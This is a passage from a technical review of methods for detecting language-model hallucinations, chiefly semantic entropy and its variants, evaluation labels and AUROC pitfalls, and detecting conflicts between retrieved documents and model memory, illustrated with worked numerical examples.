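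The gain from clustering itself is smaller. Semantic entropy scored 0.026 higher than the length-normalised entropy of wordings on TriviaQA and 0.014 higher on CoQA. This lead grew with model size and the number of samples, though in CoQA tests with up to 20 samples, using more than ten brought no significant improvement. Semantic entropy also did far better than P(True), but that comparison used smaller models and fewer worked examples than Kadavath and colleagues had used.

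Both question sets favor short answers, which limits how much clustering can help. A reference answer in TriviaQA, for example, is usually one word or a short phrase, so there are few ways to rephrase it. The flawed estimator also lowered the score, and according to the blog post, bugs in how the code handled tokens made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been. The original experiments are therefore a weak test of the idea.

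The temperature affected the results because it changes both how varied and how accurate the samples are. The samples are nearly identical when it is too low, which reveals little about the alternatives, and they become less accurate and then incoherent when it is too high. A temperature of 0.5 gave the best AUROC on both question sets. The clustering step depends on having sensible text to compare, and at 1.5 many answers on CoQA were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage. At that temperature, the small model's clustering decisions were right only 61% of the time in a hand check of 100, and the ordinary entropy of wordings did better than semantic entropy.

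Kuhn and colleagues marked a separate answer right or wrong, not one of the ten samples. They generated it with beam search, which keeps several partial answers and extends the most probable ones. Semantic entropy measures the spread of answers to a question, so it is the same whichever answer the user sees. In the Paris example, it would be 0.33 whether the user received "Paris" or "London", while a token score would differ between the two.

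### Marking answers by word overlap

An AUROC is only as reliable as the labels that mark answers right or wrong. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as right if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, exceeded 0.3. This rule can reject a correct answer because it is a full sentence, and it can also accept a false one. Janiak and colleagues (2025) give an example of the second mistake in *The Illusion of Progress*. Asked how many episodes a television season had, a model replied "23 episodes" when the reference was "24 episodes". Half of the words match, so the false answer scores 0.5 and counts as right.

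To check the automatic labels, Kuhn and colleagues graded 200 of the largest model's answers by hand on both question sets. The automatic labels agreed with theirs 96% of the time on TriviaQA and 89% on CoQA. They also tried a stricter rule on TriviaQA, requiring an exact match instead of an overlap above 0.3. This lowered the share of answers marked right from 51% to 39%, but the AUROC of semantic entropy stayed at 0.83, and its lead over length-normalised entropy narrowed only from 0.026 to 0.020.

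The CoQA result is less secure and gives only thin evidence that clustering by meaning beats length normalisation. An error rate of 11% means that about 22 answers in 200 were mislabelled, while only about 35 in 200 were labelled "wrong". Mislabelled answers could therefore make up a large part of the "wrong" group, one of the two that the AUROC compares. The lead of clustering by meaning also shrank from 0.014 to 0.009 when the threshold rose to 0.5, and to 0.002 with exact matching.

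### Replacing the labels

Janiak and colleagues graded answers from newer chat models twice, first with the 0.3 threshold and then with another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which compared the meaning of each answer with that of the reference. They tested Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion) on three sets of questions, drawing ten samples per question. The table gives the average AUROC for prompts without worked examples.

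| Score | Llama, overlap labels | Llama, model labels | Mistral, overlap labels | Mistral, model labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

Under overlap labels, the number of tokens in an answer predicted errors better than both uncertainty scores did, and it was almost perfect for Mistral because Mistral tended to reply in sentences. On questions people had typed into Google, 7.8% of Mistral's answers were right under overlap labels, compared with 39.0% according to the language model judge. So at least four-fifths of the answers the judge accepted counted as errors under the overlap rule. This is the length bias that Santilli and colleagues found. Janiak and colleagues confirmed it by repeating sentences in Mistral's answers. Four repetitions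 added no information but raised the AUROC under overlap labels from 0.852 to 0.964 on the same questions.

The paper's most quoted figure is a 45.9% drop in perplexity's AUROC for Mistral on those questions, from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues divided the difference by the lower number. Dividing by the starting value, as is usual, gives 31%. Both percentages understate the loss, because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Perplexity's apparent advantage over guessing shrank by about three-quarters.

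Semantic entropy held up better than the other published methods tested. Its score rose slightly on Llama and fell by 0.07 on Mistral, where it still had the highest average. But its advantage depends on the prompt. When the prompt included five worked examples to show the expected short format, perplexity scored 0.784 on Llama under the language model's labels, and semantic entropy scored 0.773. On Mistral, semantic entropy still clearly led perplexity, 0.732 to 0.635. Measures of length also remained within about 0.02 of semantic entropy in this setting. Variation in the samples' length scored 0.751 on Llama, and their average length scored 0.713 on Mistral. Semantic entropy may partly be detecting that models tend to write more, and less consistently, when they are wrong.

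The human check in this paper supports the language model's grades but is weak evidence of how often overlap labels fail. Three people graded 200 of Mistral's answers. Their agreement was 0.72 with the language model and 0.14 with the overlap labels, where 1 is perfect. Janiak and colleagues had chosen these answers because the two kinds of label conflicted, so a low figure for one of them was to be expected.

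This probably undermines the 2023 results less than it undermines later work that used overlap labels on chat models. The OPT models saw ten worked examples on TriviaQA and gave short answers, and the overlap labels there matched human ones 96% of the time. The overlap rule breaks down when answers are full sentences. The 2024 follow-up paper on semantic entropy, which tested longer answers, switched to using language models to judge correctness. According to Santilli and colleagues, it also used a word-overlap measure with a threshold of 0.3.

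### Errors in the new labels

Language models also make grading errors. Santilli and colleagues proved that if these errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, they can pull its AUROC toward 0.5 but do not systematically favour any method. If the errors are related to the score, they distort the ranking of methods, and collecting more answers does not correct this. Ielanskyi and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, showed that a researcher could raise a method's ranking just by choosing a grading formula that suits it. They also pointed out that a language model may grade the same answer differently on different runs, which most earlier work had ignored.

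Few researchers check automatic grades against human ones. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text, published from 2020 to March 2026 in the main archive for computational linguistics. Of these, 61 used automatic grading, and only 14 of the 61 (23%) compared the grades with human ones. Nineteen papers still used word overlap.

Ilia and Aziz then graded answers by hand and compared seven uncertainty scores under human and automatic labels. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on 100 trivia questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76 under the human labels and ranked fourth. Asking the model to state its confidence ranked first, with 0.92. ROUGE-L was a mediocre grader at a threshold of 0.3 and a good one at 0.1, a threshold that suits longer answers better. Good graders, which included two language models, lowered the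 AUROC of the best score by 0.11 on average, and mediocre graders lowered it by 0.22, but both kinds lowered the AUROC of semantic entropy by only 0.03.

Across the 12 combinations of model and question set that Ilia and Aziz tried, grading errors generally lowered the measured performance of the most informative scores the most, and often made the weakest scores look better than they were. Semantic entropy's steadiness in the results of Janiak and colleagues could therefore mean that it is robust to grading errors, or that it was less informative to begin with. With 100 answers per combination, the exact rankings are uncertain, but Ilia and Aziz found that 100 human grades were enough to tell good graders from bad ones. They recommend using such grades to check the ranking of the uncertainty scores as well as the labels, because graders with similar accuracy produced quite different rankings.

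## Later versions of semantic entropy and other measures of disagreement

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal revised the 2023 method and narrowed their claim to say that it detects only confabulations. In one example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, although the prompt is the same. They exclude errors learned from bad training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and false statements that training rewarded, since the model may repeat these in every sample.

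### The 2024 estimators

The main estimator still uses token probabilities, normalised for length, so the total for a meaning cluster can exceed one. Suppose two wordings of "Paris" have normalised probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, and one answer of "London" has 0.5. The totals are 1.5 and 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues divide each by their sum, which gives 0.75 and 0.25 and an entropy of 0.81 bits. (Entropies in this section are in bits.)

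Their second estimator, discrete semantic entropy, uses the share of samples in each cluster instead of token probabilities, so it also works with models whose providers withhold those probabilities. In the same example, Paris is the answer in two of the three samples, so the shares are 2/3 and 1/3 and the entropy is 0.92. In the tests, the discrete estimator performed about as well as the main one.

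The discrete version is coarse because ten matching samples always score zero. A model that gives a different answer 5% of the time will still produce ten matching samples in 60% of cases, and will then score the same as a model that never varies.

### Results on sentence-length answers

In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on each of five sets of questions covering trivia, Google searches, biomedicine, general knowledge and elementary mathematics. For each question, they drew ten samples at temperature 1 and used GPT-3.5 to decide which samples entailed each other. They also generated one answer at temperature 0.1, which GPT-4 marked right or wrong.

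| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with sampled answers in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy of wordings | 0.691 |
| Trained classifier | 0.687 |

Clustering by meaning raised the AUROC by 0.099 over the entropy of wordings, compared with 0.026 on trivia in the 2023 experiments. The larger gain makes sense because these answers were full sentences. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. P(True) seemed to improve as models grew, so semantic entropy's advantage over it may be smaller for more capable models.

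The trained classifier uses the model's internal state to predict whether an answer is correct. Farquhar and colleagues reason that such a classifier can learn to spot errors of any kind, including consistent ones. Because it still did worse than a method that detects only arbitrary errors, they conclude that confabulations are a principal type of error. This is weak evidence, because the classifier was trained on only 400 marked answers per question set and may have been a poor one. The AUROC also covers wrong answers of every kind, so it does not directly show how many were confabulations.

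The earlier false alarm, in which the method separated a full date from a year, came from a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Two of the three samples gave the date as 1 October 1998 and the third gave only 1998. These answers were compatible, but the split has a discrete entropy of 0.92 bits, close to the maximum for two clusters. The entropy of wordings raised no alarm because the sentences were nearly identical.

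### Splitting a long answer into claims

A paragraph makes many statements, and two paragraphs can agree on some and differ on others. Generating the paragraph again doesn't solve the problem, because the new version may describe the person's family where the old one described a career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore check each claim separately:

1. A language model splits the paragraph into single factual claims.
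2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim could answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. The method computes the discrete semantic entropy of the three answers and the original claim together.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's warning score.

If a biography says that Edith Marlow designed the library in 1931, one question might be when she designed it. The entropy is zero if three new answers are all 1931, and 1.5 bits if they are 1928, 1931 and 1940, counting the original 1931 as a fourth answer. GPT-4 sometimes declined to answer, so the method assigns the maximum score when more than half of the answers contain phrases such as "unknown" or "not available".

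This procedure also uses a looser test of shared meaning, in which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This would put the two BSkyB dates in one cluster. It can also hide uncertainty, since "the 1930s" would match both 1931 and 1938.

The test used GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, of which 45 were false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than either asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true or using a version of P(True). But when the researchers discarded the 20% of claims that each method rated most doubtful, the claims left after using P(True) were slightly more accurate. The main source of mistakes was the second step, because the generated questions sometimes missed the point of the claim. The experiment shows that the approach can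 work, but 45 false claims from one model are weak evidence of how well it would work elsewhere.

### The cost of sampling

According to an estimate in the blog post accompanying the 2024 paper, semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computing as a single answer. About five samples are enough, according to the post, and the rest of the computing goes to comparing them. Having a model reason step by step often takes about as much computing, the post notes. That comparison is less reassuring for a model that already reasons at length before every answer, because each extra sample repeats the reasoning. Long answers take even more computing to check. The biographies had about seven claims each, and each claim required 18 new answers, so checking one biography took nearly 130.

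Using fewer samples makes the estimate less precise. If a second meaning has a probability of 0.2, five samples miss it 33% of the time, and ten samples miss it 11% of the time. Aichberger and colleagues, who criticised the 2023 formula, propose searching deliberately for other meanings. For example, in "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", changing "proposed" to "introduced" preserves the meaning, but changing "Einstein" to "Schweitzer" alters it. Their method finds the tokens that matter most to the meaning, substitutes likely alternatives and lets the model continue from there. This produces unusual answers more often than ordinary sampling would, so the method weights each answer by its probability under the model divided by its probability under the altered procedure.

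*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* draws more samples for harder questions. It uses Bayesian statistics, which start from prior expectations and update them with each sample. It matched the performance of the 2024 method with 53% as many samples.

### Votes, contradictions and similarity

Other measures use the same repeated samples but compare them differently. The simplest is the vote share from self-consistency, a method Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022 to improve answers to reasoning problems. The method samples several chains of reasoning and returns the most common final answer. If seven chains out of ten end in the same number, the vote share is 0.7 and the warning score is 0.3. This works well for numbers and multiple-choice letters, which are easy to match, but free text requires a test of shared meaning like the one semantic entropy uses.

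SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, scores each sentence of a long answer. The model writes a main passage and then several more from the same prompt. For each sentence in the main passage, a small entailment model estimates the probability that each of the other passages contradicts it, and the average of these probabilities is the sentence's score. If five passages give contradiction probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 for "Edith Marlow studied in Leeds", its score is 0.7. Other versions use a similarity measure or simple word counts instead of the contradiction test. Unlike semantic entropy, which gives one score to a question, SelfCheckGPT scores the text the user will read and shows which sentences are doubtful.

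In *SelfCheck-Eval*, Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues (2026) tested several methods that compare samples. They used the usual test set for SelfCheckGPT and GPT-4o's solutions to 998 competition mathematics problems. They report that the usual test set consists of 238 generated biographies with 1,908 sentences, 73% of which people marked as at least partly inaccurate. The methods worked well on the biographies. On the mathematics, they caught wrong solutions but had difficulty recognising right ones. Comparing whole solutions can give a misleading measure of agreement, because two solutions can share nearly every step but end in different numbers, or reach the same number by different routes. Because 86% of the mathematics solutions contained errors, even a detector that flagged every solution would have been right 86% of the time.

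Lin, Trivedi and Sun proposed a family of scores in 2023 that avoid sorting samples into separate clusters. They treat the samples as points in a graph and give each pair a similarity between 0 and 1. The simplest score uses the degree of each sample, which is the sum of its similarities to all samples, including itself. With m samples, the warning score is

1 − (sum of all degrees) / m².

One measure of disagreement is one minus the average similarity between samples. Other scores measure how far each sample lies from the centre of all the samples, or use the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the similarities, to estimate how many separate groups the samples form.

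### One set of samples, scored four ways

Suppose a model answers the question of when the town library opened with "1931", "in 1931", "May 1931", "spring 1931" and "1978". Under the strict entailment test, the first two answers share a cluster and the others are each alone. The top cluster has two of the five votes, so the vote share is 0.4. The discrete semantic entropy is

0.4 × 1.32 + 3 × 0.2 × 2.32 = 1.92 bits,

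which is high, given that the maximum for five samples is 2.32.

For the graph score, let answers with the same meaning have a similarity of 1, compatible dates 0.8 and contradictory dates 0. The degrees are then 3.6 for each of the first two answers, 3.4 for each of the next two and 1 for "1978". They add up to 15, so the warning score is 1 − 15/25, or 0.40. The low degree of "1978" also identifies it as the answer that disagrees with the others.

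The table compares this set with two others. The last column gives the kernel entropy, which the next paragraph explains.

| Five samples | Vote share | Discrete semantic entropy | Graph score | Kernel entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931, in 1931, May 1931, spring 1931, 1978 | 0.4 | 1.92 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| 1931, in 1931, 1902, 1955, 1978 | 0.4 | 1.92 | 0.72 | 1.92 |
| 1931, in 1931, 1978, in 1978, 1902 | 0.4 | 1.52 | 0.64 | 1.52 |

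The vote share is the same for all three sets because it ignores how the losing votes are divided. Semantic entropy depends on that division, but it is the same for the first two sets, even though four answers in the first set agree on the year. The graph score and the kernel entropy both indicate the least doubt for the first set.

*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes kernel language entropy, which applies entropy to the table of similarities, called a kernel. The method scales the table so that its diagonal adds up to one, then takes the entropy of its eigenvalues, a set of numbers that summarise the table's structure. None of the eigenvalues can be negative, because the method treats them as probabilities. For two samples with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, so the entropy is 1 bit when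 s is 0, 0.47 bits when s is 0.8 and zero when s is 1. When every similarity is 0 or 1 and the samples form clean clusters, the eigenvalues are the clusters' shares of the samples. The result then equals discrete semantic entropy, which is why the two columns match for the second and third sets.

These gradual measures depend on the source of their similarity scores, which is often a sentence embedding. An embedding turns each answer into a list of numbers so that related texts get similar lists. Answers such as "1931" and "1932" can therefore score as similar even though they contradict each other. To address this, *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum* multiplies the embedding similarity by a score for mutual entailment and takes the square root. If the embedding gives the two years 0.9 and the entailment model gives them 0.1, the combined similarity is 0.3. It also replaces the usual entropy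 with Rényi entropy, which has an adjustable setting for how much rare meanings count. This adds to the settings that must be chosen, and the best choice may differ between tasks.

### Predicting semantic entropy without sampling

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, tried to eliminate the extra computation that sampling requires. A model processes each token through a series of layers, and at every layer it computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small program that learns to predict something from these numbers, in this case whether the semantic entropy of a question would be high or low.

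To train the probe, Kossen and colleagues generated one answer to each training question, mostly taking likely tokens, and saved the hidden state. They then drew ten samples, calculated their discrete semantic entropy and labelled it high or low, using the cutoff that made the values within each group as similar as possible. They then fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. Training used 2,000 examples for short answers and 1,000 for long ones, and no one had to mark answers right or wrong.

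Once trained, the probe needs only one answer. It can also run on the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, with slightly worse results. For short answers, its AUROC for predicting high semantic entropy was between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model, the questions and the layer. The upper end overstates how well the method works, because one set contained many yes-or-no questions, which allow few different meanings. For a weaker model, recognising these questions was enough to predict low entropy.

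Kossen and colleagues also tested whether the probe responds to the model's uncertainty or only to the type of question. When they gave the model a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, the measured semantic entropy fell by nearly three-quarters. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had not been trained on questions with passages.

They also compared the probe with one trained directly on right and wrong answers. The two detected errors about equally well on questions like those in training. On new kinds of questions, the semantic entropy probe's AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher on average, depending on the model and answer length. One possible reason is that the other probe learned which subjects the model tended to get wrong in the probe's training set, which does not help with different subjects. The semantic entropy probe takes less computation than calculating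 semantic entropy from ten samples, but it detected errors less well.

### Rankings in 2026

In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on 16 detectors, using 17 datasets. They used four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, and drew five samples per question. They graded the answers with GPT-4o-mini and excluded refusals. The table shows the AUROC for some of the methods, averaged over the four models.

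| Method | What it uses | Question answering | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, a trained classifier | Hidden states and marked answers | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | Probability of "False" | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden states | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction version | Five samples | 0.67 | 0.72 |
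| Similarity of wording between samples | Five samples | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy | Five samples and their probabilities | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Semantic entropy comes last in both columns, far below its average of 0.79 in 2024. Unlike the 2024 tests, the question-answering column includes multiple-choice questions, questions about a supplied passage and questions designed to trigger popular misconceptions. These tests also used five samples instead of ten, which gives a rougher estimate. In mathematics, the models wrote out their reasoning, while in 2024 they answered in a sentence. If the clustering program compares whole solutions, it may put nearly every sample in its own cluster, so almost every question gets the maximum score. This would explain why semantic entropy is close to guessing in mathematics while cruder comparisons of wording do well.

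Surprisingly, the probe beats the score it was trained to predict. On question answering, it leads by 0.19 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.14 for the larger Qwen model, but it has no lead for the smallest Llama model. This may be partly because Li and colleagues trained and tested the probe on different questions from the same dataset, which is easier than predicting errors on new kinds of questions. Training on many questions may also smooth out some of the noise in five-sample estimates. Together, the two studies leave it uncertain how much accuracy is lost when a probe replaces sampling.

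SAPLMA has the same advantage, and it also learns from marked answers. It scores highest on question answering when such answers exist for the right kind of question, but Kossen and colleagues found that this type of classifier adapts poorly to new kinds. Perplexity requires neither training nor extra samples, so its 0.70 is the more relevant comparison for a new task. By these figures, the extra samples did not improve results on question answering. Li and colleagues found that repeated sampling was more competitive on reasoning and programming, though it always took more computation.

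Li and colleagues report more than 500 averages, and none is below 0.5, although many are close to it. The weakest results are somewhat suspect, because scores that are no better than guessing should sometimes fall slightly below 0.5 by chance. Choosing the direction of a score after seeing the results would produce this pattern and make a useless detector look slightly informative.

In a smaller comparison, *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), semantic entropy tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, the reverse of what is expected. The study tested six methods on 600 answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Asking the model to evaluate its own answer had an AUROC of 0.688. Self-consistency, measured here as the share of claims that pairs of samples had in common, had an AUROC of 0.638. These results pool three subject areas whose error rates differed by a factor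 of up to 37. If samples vary more in a subject where the model is usually right, pooling can reverse the ranking even when the score works within each subject. Because the models were so small and each subject had only 50 questions, the reversal is weak evidence against semantic entropy in general.

### Languages with little training data

Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, asked whether these methods still work in languages that are less common in training data. They tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Some questions were about capitals, countries and official languages, and others were multiple-choice questions in science and the humanities. Their version of semantic entropy clustered answers by the similarity of their multilingual embeddings instead of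 by entailment, and their version of SelfCheckGPT used word counts. They also trained a classifier on the models' internal signals. The table gives averages over the four models for questions about capitals.

| Language | Answers marked right | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT | Classifier trained in that language | Classifier trained in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
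| German | 64% | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Hindi | 32% | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Bengali | 28% | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Urdu | 26% | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

Datta and colleagues conclude that the detectors are relatively robust, because their AUROC falls much less than the models' accuracy. This comparison overstates their robustness, since guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. Between English and Urdu, semantic entropy's advantage over guessing shrinks from 0.21 to 0.09, a loss of 57%, while accuracy falls by a similar 66%. The trained classifier loses about a third of its advantage, and SelfCheckGPT loses less than a third. Results also depend on the subject. On questions about official languages, semantic entropy's AUROC averaged 0.68 in English and 0.69 in Urdu, although accuracy fell from 81% to 38%.

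Marking errors may account for some of the decline on capitals. The researchers counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer. When they checked 50 answers about capitals in each language by hand, they found that this rule had marked 90% of the English answers and 80% of the Urdu ones correctly. Outside English, most of its mistakes were correct answers marked wrong because they spelled the name differently. If the samples agreed on such an answer, the test would count their low entropy as a missed error.

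The classifier's advantage depends on having marked answers in the right language. When Datta and colleagues trained it only on English, it did worse than both sampling methods in the other four languages, and barely better than guessing in Urdu. Training it on all five languages raised its Urdu score to 0.67, the same score SelfCheckGPT achieved without any marked answers.

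## The case for conflict between retrieved text and memory

When a search places a document in the prompt, repeated samples can agree because they all copy the same error from it. If the search finds the library leaflet with the closing time misprinted as 7 p.m., the model may answer 7 p.m. in all ten samples, which gives a semantic entropy of zero. Without the leaflet, the same model answers 4 p.m. Supporters of using conflict as a warning argue for detecting this difference between document and memory, which sampling with the document in the prompt can miss.

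A conflict is different from an error. In the table below, the closing time in the model's memory is 4 p.m., and the true closing time is 5 p.m.

| What the model does | Time in the document | Answer | Conflict with memory | Supported by the document | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the current page | 5 p.m. | 5 p.m. | yes | yes | yes |
| Follows the misprinted leaflet | 7 p.m. | 7 p.m. | yes | yes | no |
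| Ignores the current page | 5 p.m. | 4 p.m. | yes | no | no |
| Follows an old copy of the page | 4 p.m. | 4 p.m. | no | yes | no |

A perfect conflict detector would flag every case except the old copy. A perfect detector of unsupported answers would flag only the ignored page, and a perfect detector of false answers would flag every case except the current page used correctly. Published methods are designed to predict different columns of this table, so a method's high score on one column is not evidence that it would do well on another.

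### Three kinds of conflict

*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes context-memory conflict from two other kinds. In inter-context conflict, the retrieved documents contradict each other. If one web page gives 5 p.m. and another gives 7 p.m., comparing the pages is enough to find the conflict. In intra-memory conflict, the model's own knowledge is contradictory, and the model gives different answers to differently worded versions of the same question with no document present. Such conflicts are one cause of disagreement across samples. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) counts only two notable studies of intra-memory conflict, one of which found that models are more uncertain about disputable facts than about settled ones.

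Xu and colleagues attribute context-memory conflict mainly to facts that changed after training and to false information in the documents, which attackers sometimes plant. They also point out that whether a document causes a conflict depends on the model. A page that gives a new closing time of 5 p.m. conflicts with the memory of a model trained on the old hours, but not with that of a model trained on the new ones. A fair test must therefore check what each model has memorized.

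Most tests also use artificial conflicts. Of the five context-memory datasets that Xu and colleagues list, four contain text written by a language model and one contains text in which names or other entities were swapped. A real conflict can be harder to recognise, for example when a page gives new hours that apply only in winter.

### Comparing answers with and without the document

The simplest method is to ask the model the question twice, once with the retrieved document and once without, and check whether the two answers mean the same thing. This requires only the text of the answers, so it works with any model, and for a short factual question the second answer adds little computation.

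This comparison can indicate a conflict where none exists. A model with no memory of the library might guess noon without the document and answer 5 p.m. with it. The answers differ, but the document didn't contradict any memory. Drawing several samples without the document would help distinguish a memory from a guess, because a memory should produce mostly the same answer each time.

The comparison can also miss a real conflict. If the model ignores the current page, it answers 4 p.m. both times and the two answers match, even though the page should have changed the answer. To catch this, the system has to compare the remembered answer with the page itself, for instance by using an entailment model to check whether the page supports "4 p.m."

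### Comparing next-token distributions

A finer comparison uses the model's probabilities. At each step, the software runs the model with and without the document, keeping the question and the answer so far the same, and measures how far apart the two next-token distributions are. The usual measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

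where KL(P‖M) is the sum of p log(p/m) over all tokens. With natural logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to log 2, or about 0.69, for distributions with no token in common.

Suppose the model gives 4 p.m. and 5 p.m. probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 without the page, and 0.1 and 0.9 with it. (For simplicity, treat each time as one token.) The average is (0.45, 0.55). The two KL terms are

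0.8 log(0.8/0.45) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.55) = 0.258

0.1 log(0.1/0.45) + 0.9 log(0.9/0.55) = 0.293

and half of their sum is about 0.28. If the page had instead confirmed the old hours and moved the probabilities to 0.95 and 0.05, the divergence would have been only 0.03.

The divergence measures how much the document changes the prediction, which is not quite the same as contradiction. A model with no information about when the library closes might give each of ten possible times a probability of 0.1. If the page raises one of them to 0.91 and lowers the others to 0.01 each, the divergence is 0.38. This is higher than in the real conflict, although the page has only supplied missing information.

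The change in entropy distinguishes these two cases. Entropy falls by 0.18 when the page overrides the remembered time and by 1.80 when it fills a gap in memory. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) describes CoCoA, a method that uses this change alongside another measure of divergence and a measure of how clearly the document favours one token.

*AdaCAD* (2024) uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to adjust the answer as the model writes it. A model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token before converting the scores to probabilities. The method replaces the logits with

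(1 + α) × logits with the document − α × logits without it,

where α is the divergence at that step. In the library example, α is 0.28 and the probability of 5 p.m. rises from 0.90 to 0.96. An older method fixes α at 1, which would raise it to more than 0.99. Both push the model towards the document even if the document is wrong, since the divergence, as *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) points out, does not depend on whether the document is right.

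### FIDES and its three signals

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FIDES*, add two measurements from inside the model. Their method takes the question, the document and the answer so far, runs the model with and without the document, and computes three signals for each new token:

- Opposition is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two next-token distributions.
- Shift is the distance between the hidden states with and without the document. The method scales each hidden state to length one, averages the distances over all layers and divides by 10.
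- Noise compares the model's prediction at its middle layer with its final prediction, using only the run with the document. It is the KL divergence between them, divided by 5 and capped at 1.

The middle layer does not normally produce a prediction. A technique called the logit lens obtains one by treating the hidden state at that layer as if it were the last. The combined score is

0.5 × Opposition + 0.3 × Shift + 0.2 × Noise,

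and α is 1.5 times this score, with a minimum of 0.1. If Opposition is 0.28, Shift 0.08 and Noise 0.80, the score is 0.32 and α is 0.49, which raises the probability of 5 p.m. from 0.90 to 0.98.

Yu and colleagues tested on three sets of 8,000 questions, with passages edited to support a false answer. One passage, for example, gave helium as the element with atomic number 1. They kept only questions the model could answer correctly without a document, so that the edited passage would contradict the model's own answer. Their main measure was context fidelity, the share of answers that match the edited passage. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on one set, it was 70% with ordinary retrieval, 84% with AdaCAD and 88% with FIDES. Higher fidelity here means more false answers, and Yu and colleagues state that the method can follow wrong evidence.

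They also report an AUROC of 0.923, which is the chance that a token in the answer gets a higher α than a token elsewhere in the text. This shows that α tends to be higher where the document matters, but it does not measure how well α separates conflicts from agreement, or false answers from true ones.

Opposition averaged 0.58 on answer tokens and 0.02 on function words such as "the" and "of". The average over all 5,712 tokens in the analysis works out to 0.12. Averaging the divergence over a whole answer therefore dilutes a strong conflict, just as a mean log-probability dilutes the signal from one doubtful name.

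Evidence that the combined score responds to conflict itself is mixed. The improvement over ordinary retrieval was 20 points on the questions with the highest divergence at the first token, about double the improvement on those with the lowest. But for the same Llama model, α averaged 0.51 on unedited passages, where document and memory agree, while the token figures for edited passages imply an average of 0.34. A score that detects conflict should be higher on the edited passages, though different answer lengths might explain the reversal.

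The reported averages do not fit the formula either. Yu and colleagues report a mean α of 0.84 on answer tokens, but with their averages for Opposition and Shift, the formula gives at most 0.77, even if Noise is always at its maximum. The gains in context fidelity may well be real, but the explanation of how the signals produce them needs checking.

### Detectors trained to recognise a conflict

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2026), first released in October 2025, trains a probe to detect conflicts from a language model's hidden states. GPT-4o splits the retrieved document into single statements, and a small embedding model selects those most similar to the question. The language model then processes each statement, and the probe uses the resulting hidden state to label the statement as agreeing or conflicting with the model's memory.

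The probes were trained on MQuAKE, a dataset for research on editing what models know. It pairs original facts with altered versions, which serve as examples of agreement and conflict respectively. On held-out MQuAKE statements, the probes for three models were right 97% to 98% of the time. On three sets of questions with supplied passages, accuracy fell to between 80% and 89%. These figures measure whether the probe recognises a conflict, not whether the final answer is wrong.

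Suppose a probe correctly classifies 87% of the statements that conflict with memory and 87% of those that don't. If one statement in ten conflicts with memory, only 43% of the statements the probe flags will actually conflict.

The probe may also not be detecting conflict with a model's memory. Its labels come from the dataset, so they are correct only if the model remembers the original fact. The probe could do well just by recognising statements that are false or sound unusual. Testing it on facts that the model remembers wrongly would separate these explanations, because the true statement would then be the one that conflicts with the model's memory.

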